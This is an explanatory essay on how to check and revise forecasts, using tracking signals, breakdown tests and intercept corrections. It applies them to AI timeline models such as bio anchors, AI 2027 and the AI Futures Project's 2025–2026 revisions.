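Companies that forecast demand for thousands of products can't inspect every forecast, so many of them use a tracking signal to find the biased ones. It divides the sum of the errors by their average size:

tracking signal = Σ*e*ₜ / ((1/*n*) Σ|*e*ₜ|).

Errors in both directions mostly cancel, which keeps the signal near zero. A common rule is to investigate when it reaches 4 or −4.

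Suppose the invented forecaster measured her 1.3 units in four half-yearly steps. The next table compares each step with her original forecast of 0.5 units per half-year and with a forecast she revised after every measurement. She made the revisions with the weighting formula. If her scatter of 0.5 over two years comes from independent half-years, the formula gives the observed pace a weight of *n*/(*n* + 4) after *n* half-years.

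| Period | Actual gain | Original forecast | Error | Revised forecast | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| January–June 2025 | 0.20 | 0.50 | −0.30 | 0.50 | −0.30 |
| July–December 2025 | 0.30 | 0.50 | −0.20 | 0.42 | −0.12 |
| January–June 2026 | 0.45 | 0.50 | −0.05 | 0.40 | +0.05 |
| July–December 2026 | 0.35 | 0.50 | −0.15 | 0.41 | −0.06 |
| Sum | | | −0.70 | | −0.43 |
| Average size | | | 0.175 | | 0.13 |
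| Tracking signal | | | −4.0 | | −3.2 |

The signal of −4.0 shows that the original pace was too high, which she already knew. It doesn't show that her model is wrong, because the model allowed for a slow long-run pace, which would make every error negative. The revised forecasts test the model better. Their signal is −3.2, but most of that comes from the first half-year, before she had any data to revise with. Without that period the signal is −1.7, so conditioning seems to be correcting the error.

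The signal is also easy to set off with so few errors. Four errors with the same sign always give 4 or −4, however small they are. An unbiased forecaster with independent errors would get four of the same sign one time in eight.

Economists have more formal tests. Raffaella Giacomini and Barbara Rossi proposed one in 2009 for what they called forecast breakdown. They take the loss from each new forecast, such as its squared error, and subtract the average loss from the period used to fit the model. If *S* is the average of these differences over *n* forecasts and *s* is their standard deviation, adjusted for any correlation over time, the test statistic is

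*t* = √*n* × *S* / *s*.

A value above about 1.6 means the model is forecasting significantly worse than expected from its past fit. Giacomini and Rossi found such a breakdown in forecasts of American inflation based on unemployment.

A milestone forecaster rarely has a fitting period to compare with, but her model implies how large her errors should be. If she divides each error by the model's standard deviation for it and squares the result, the squares should average about 1. The measured pace of 0.65 gives 0.37, and a pace of 0.28 would have given 3.2. An average that stays well above 1 over several revisions suggests that the model is too confident, even if some errors are positive and others negative.

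### Intercept corrections as a stopgap

When an economic model starts erring in one direction, forecasters often have to publish another forecast before they know why. They usually apply an intercept correction, which adds the recent error to the model's output. If the model's last inflation forecast was one percentage point too low, they raise the next one by one point without changing the equations.

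Michael Clements and David Hendry worked out in the 1990s when this should help. Suppose a model's errors are independent, with mean zero and variance σ², and then a break adds δ to every later error. The table gives the expected squared error of the next forecast.

| | No correction | Corrected by the last error |
|---|---|---|
| No break | σ² | 2σ² |
| Break before the last error | σ² + δ² | 2σ² |
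| Break after the last error | σ² + δ² | 2σ² + δ² |

The correction removes the shift but adds the random part of the last error to the new forecast. It helps only if the break has already happened and is larger than the usual noise. If there has been no break, the correction doubles the expected squared error. Averaging the last four errors adds only a quarter of the noise variance σ², provided that all four came after the break.

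Clements and Hendry argued that shifts in average levels cause most of the serious failures in economic forecasting, which would explain why a crude correction to a model's output often works. Kenneth Wallis and John Whitley had already found in 1991 that forecasters' adjustments to British economic models generally made the forecasts more accurate.

Repeated corrections in the same direction are a good reason to rebuild the model. The hypothetical forecaster could subtract her shortfall of 0.7 units from every future value on her original path. The path would then reach the milestone in September 2031, the same date as under the rule that treats the slow start as a one-off. But if the pace itself has fallen, the path's error will grow and she will need another correction at every revision.

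### Biological anchors: sound equations with a bad input

Two older AI forecasts show how much a single wrong input can change the result. In 2020 Ajeya Cotra published a forecast based on "biological anchors", which were guesses, mostly drawn from the human brain and evolution, about how much computation it would take to train AGI. She estimated how fast effective compute was growing and calculated when it would reach the required amount, with a median of around 2050. In 2023 Tom Davidson added the effect of AI speeding up AI research, which moved the median to about 2043.

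John Crox compared Cotra's and Davidson's forecasts with data from Epoch AI in 2025. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* reports that they had expected effective compute to grow about 3.6-fold a year, but it grew 10.7-fold. They were close on spending and the price of computing power. Their largest error was in algorithmic progress, the rate at which better methods reduce the computation needed for a given result. They estimated it at about 30% a year, while Epoch AI's figure was 200%. On a log scale, this error accounts for about three quarters of the gap between 3.6 and 10.7.

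The effect on the date is easy to check. Cotra's forecast involved crossing roughly twelve powers of ten.

| Assumption | Growth per year | Years to cross twelve powers of ten |
|---|---|---|
| Original inputs | 3.6-fold | 21.6 |
| Only algorithmic progress corrected | 8.3-fold | 13.1 |
| All inputs corrected | 10.7-fold | 11.7 |

The corrected inputs save about ten years here. Crox's recalculation of Davidson's full model, which doesn't assume constant growth, gave AGI in 2030.

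Cotra had based her estimate of algorithmic progress mainly on one study of image recognition, in which the computation needed to match a 2012 system had halved every 16 months, an efficiency gain of about 68% a year. She then lowered the estimate because she expected slower progress on a broad task than on a narrow benchmark that many researchers were trying to beat. Later research instead found that progress can be ten times as fast on hard tasks as on easy ones, because researchers have already found most of the improvements for the easy ones. Cotra had written that she spent less time on this input than on any other main part of the model.

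Most critics at the time focused on other problems. The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky thought the whole method was unsound and that a new paradigm would make the calculation irrelevant. According to Astral Codex Ten, no such shift had happened by 2026. The blogger nostalgebraist came closer, objecting that an elaborate model can depend on one or two guesses and giving algorithmic progress as a secondary example.

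So the remedy was to correct an input and keep the equations. Filtering could not have corrected the input. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for dangerous behaviour, pointed out that core inputs to Cotra's model, such as algorithmic efficiency, were single values instead of distributions. If every run has algorithmic progress at 30%, no filter can select runs where it is 200%. The fixed values also help explain why the model gave less than a 10% chance to dates as early as those many forecasters now expect.

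The growth rates in this comparison are real outcomes, but the 2030 date for AGI is still a forecast. Agreement between the corrected model and current opinion doesn't show that either is right.

### titotal's critique of the *AI 2027* curve

titotal's objection to the April 2025 model behind *AI 2027* went beyond its inputs. In June 2025 he argued that one of its central curves had no sound basis. *Analyzing A Critique Of The AI 2027 Timeline Forecasts* praised the critique for its detail, and for giving the group a chance to respond before publication.

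In the disputed version of the model, time horizons grow faster than exponentially because each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before. If the first doubling takes *D* months and each later one takes *r* times as long as the last, then *k* doublings take

*D*(1 − *r*ᵏ) / (1 − *r*).

As *k* increases, this approaches *D*/(1 − *r*). If *D* is 5 months and *r* is 0.9, the time horizon becomes infinite after 50 months, whatever its starting length. The table shows how long it takes to reach 2,000 hours, a working year, with the same *D* and different rates of acceleration.

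| Each doubling takes | First three doublings (months) | From 1 hour to a working year | From 1 minute to a working year |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same time as the last | 15.0 | 55 months | 84 months |
| 5% less | 14.3 | 43 months | 58 months |
| 10% less | 13.6 | 34 months | 42 months |

Three doublings take 13.6 months with the 10% acceleration and 15.0 with exponential growth, a difference that is hard to detect with measurements as uncertain as METR's. Yet the dates forecast by the two models differ by almost two years. Starting from a horizon 60 times shorter delays the result by 30 months with exponential growth but by only seven with the acceleration. In the accelerating model, the present level of AI, which we can measure best with new data, therefore has little influence on the date.

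titotal also asked what would cause the acceleration. With the model's median parameters, time horizons would at some point go from 1,000 to 10,000 years of human work in about five weeks. Computing power, training data and staff hardly change in five weeks, and a separate part of the model already covered AI's help with research. titotal suspected that the group had counted some of the same acceleration twice.

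Besides its argument about infinite horizons, the group replied that long tasks depend on general skills such as planning and noticing mistakes. An AI system that can manage a 1,000-year project probably has most of the skills it needs for a 2,000-year one, whereas going from one-minute to two-minute tasks depends more on specialised knowledge. This is a plausible reason to expect some acceleration, but it doesn't imply a figure of 10%, or that the acceleration has already begun. titotal's example concerns horizons hundreds of times longer than the one to three years that Kokotajlo has required for AC, so it matters less for the date of AC than the table does.

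titotal then ran the model backwards and found that it fitted the past badly. The group blamed this largely on a bug in its code. After the repair, the model implied more believable research speed-ups in earlier years, and the accelerating curve fitted past time horizons much better, while the exponential one fitted them worse. The group admitted that the good fit was luck, because it had not run this check before publication. A forecaster who runs her model backwards first can find such a fault without waiting for new data.

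A commenter on the critique suspected that the group had tuned the model's many free parameters to match dates it already believed. Lifland answered that he had tried not to but probably had done so to some extent, and agreed that having so many free parameters was a reason to distrust the forecasts. He added that the modelling had also changed his and Kokotajlo's dates, so it had done more than confirm what they already believed.

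If the parameters are largely judgements, revising the model's output still has some value because it shows how the forecaster's stated beliefs should change after new data. But when the data fit a 5% acceleration about as well as a 10% one, the revised date will still depend on the curve she chose.

### The rebuild of December 2025

In December 2025, the AI Futures Project pushed back its forecast for full coding automation by three to five years, largely because its new model gave a lower estimate of how much AI speeds up research before that point. Filtering the old model's runs would not have shown this change, because every run shared the assumption that the group had come to doubt. The size of the shift therefore gives a rough idea of how much uncertainty the old model's distribution left out.

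In *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), which announced the new model, Kokotajlo wrote that its results conflicted with his intuition that AC could not be more than five years away. He decided that his intuition was probably wrong and mostly followed the model. The dates that he and Lifland gave in November 2026 are closer to his original intuition. The rebuild wasn't necessarily a mistake, but a new structure is less tested than an old one, so a forecaster should give it less weight until it has made some successful predictions.

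When the group added coding uplift and revenue to the model in August 2026, the forecast dates hardly changed. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* acknowledges "huge weaknesses" in relying on time horizons alone, but the group kept the rest of the model. A partial rebuild like this is easier to check because the forecaster can run the model with the old component and then the new one.

### The miss of November 2026

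After METR's assessment of Anthropic, Lifland and colleagues filtered the existing model instead of rebuilding it, and separately looked for reasons why it had missed the acceleration. They wanted to publish quickly and warned that their analysis might contain errors, though they thought these were very unlikely to change the main conclusions.

They considered changing the parameters and changing the model itself. One of their leading candidates concerned coding by AI that is close to AC. They called the analysis highly preliminary and reached no firm conclusion. The December rebuild had lowered the estimated speed-up in the period before AC, so it makes sense to look there first.

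The cause of a failed prediction affects the next forecast, though Zvi thought that past failures mattered less than what happens next. Suppose a model predicted that AI would be speeding up progress by a factor of 1.25 in November 2026, with the part above 1 doubling every six months, but the actual factor is 1.7.

| Explanation | Doubling time from now on | Time until a fivefold speed-up | Speed-up in May 2027 |
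|---|---|---|---|
| None (the original forecast) | 6 months | 24 months | 1.5 |
| The model started too low | 6 months | 15 months | 2.4 |
| Growth is faster than the model assumed | 3.3 months | 8 months | 3.5 |

Both explanations fit the November reading perfectly, so it can't help us choose between them. A forecaster who adds a parameter to explain a surprise will nearly always succeed, so they have to test the new version on other data.

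Part of the surprise may also come from the observation, since the measured speed-up could include the effect of more computing power for experiments. Tadepalli argues that Anthropic would be foolish not to give its researchers more of it if AI had made them much more productive. In Greenblatt's model, doubling that computing power relative to its trend would make progress 1.24 times as fast even without extra help from AI. METR had ruled out faster growth in training compute as a main cause, but had not ruled out more compute for experiments. Tadepalli expects the extra compute for experiments and AI's help to matter about equally. If so, AI alone accounts for a speed-up of about 1.45, and the model would need no repair because the rough prior used above gives a 20% chance to a value that high.

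Tadepalli also doubts the staff's reports of how much AI helps them. Even a sevenfold speed-up per researcher, well below the 12-fold that staff reported, would imply that Anthropic would rather lose 98% of its researchers than its best AI systems. When OpenAI asked its own researchers a similar question, the median answer was that they would give up 40% of their team's headcount to keep the best systems instead of going back to GPT-5.2, which implies a speed-up of about 1.3. That figure comes from a different company and probably understates AI's total effect, because GPT-5.2 was already useful. Even so, 1.3 and 12 are so far apart that one set of parameters is unlikely to fit both.

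A forecaster can test for such a conflict by filtering on one indicator and checking what the remaining runs predict for another. If almost none of the runs that match Anthropic's acceleration also showed the slow growth in real research tasks that Naam found at OpenAI, at least one of three things would be wrong: an indicator, the assumption that the companies are similar, or the model. Loosening the tolerance until some runs pass both filters would only hide the problem.

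Evidence on what limits research at Anthropic would help to choose between the explanations, but *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* notes that the company redacted METR's analysis of the bottlenecks. The group could instead keep running the December structure alongside each repaired version, record what each predicts for the next assessment, and then compare how much probability each gave to the actual result. The two explanations imply speed-ups of 2.4 and 3.5 by May 2027, as the table above shows, so a second assessment as imprecise as METR's first would favour one only weakly.
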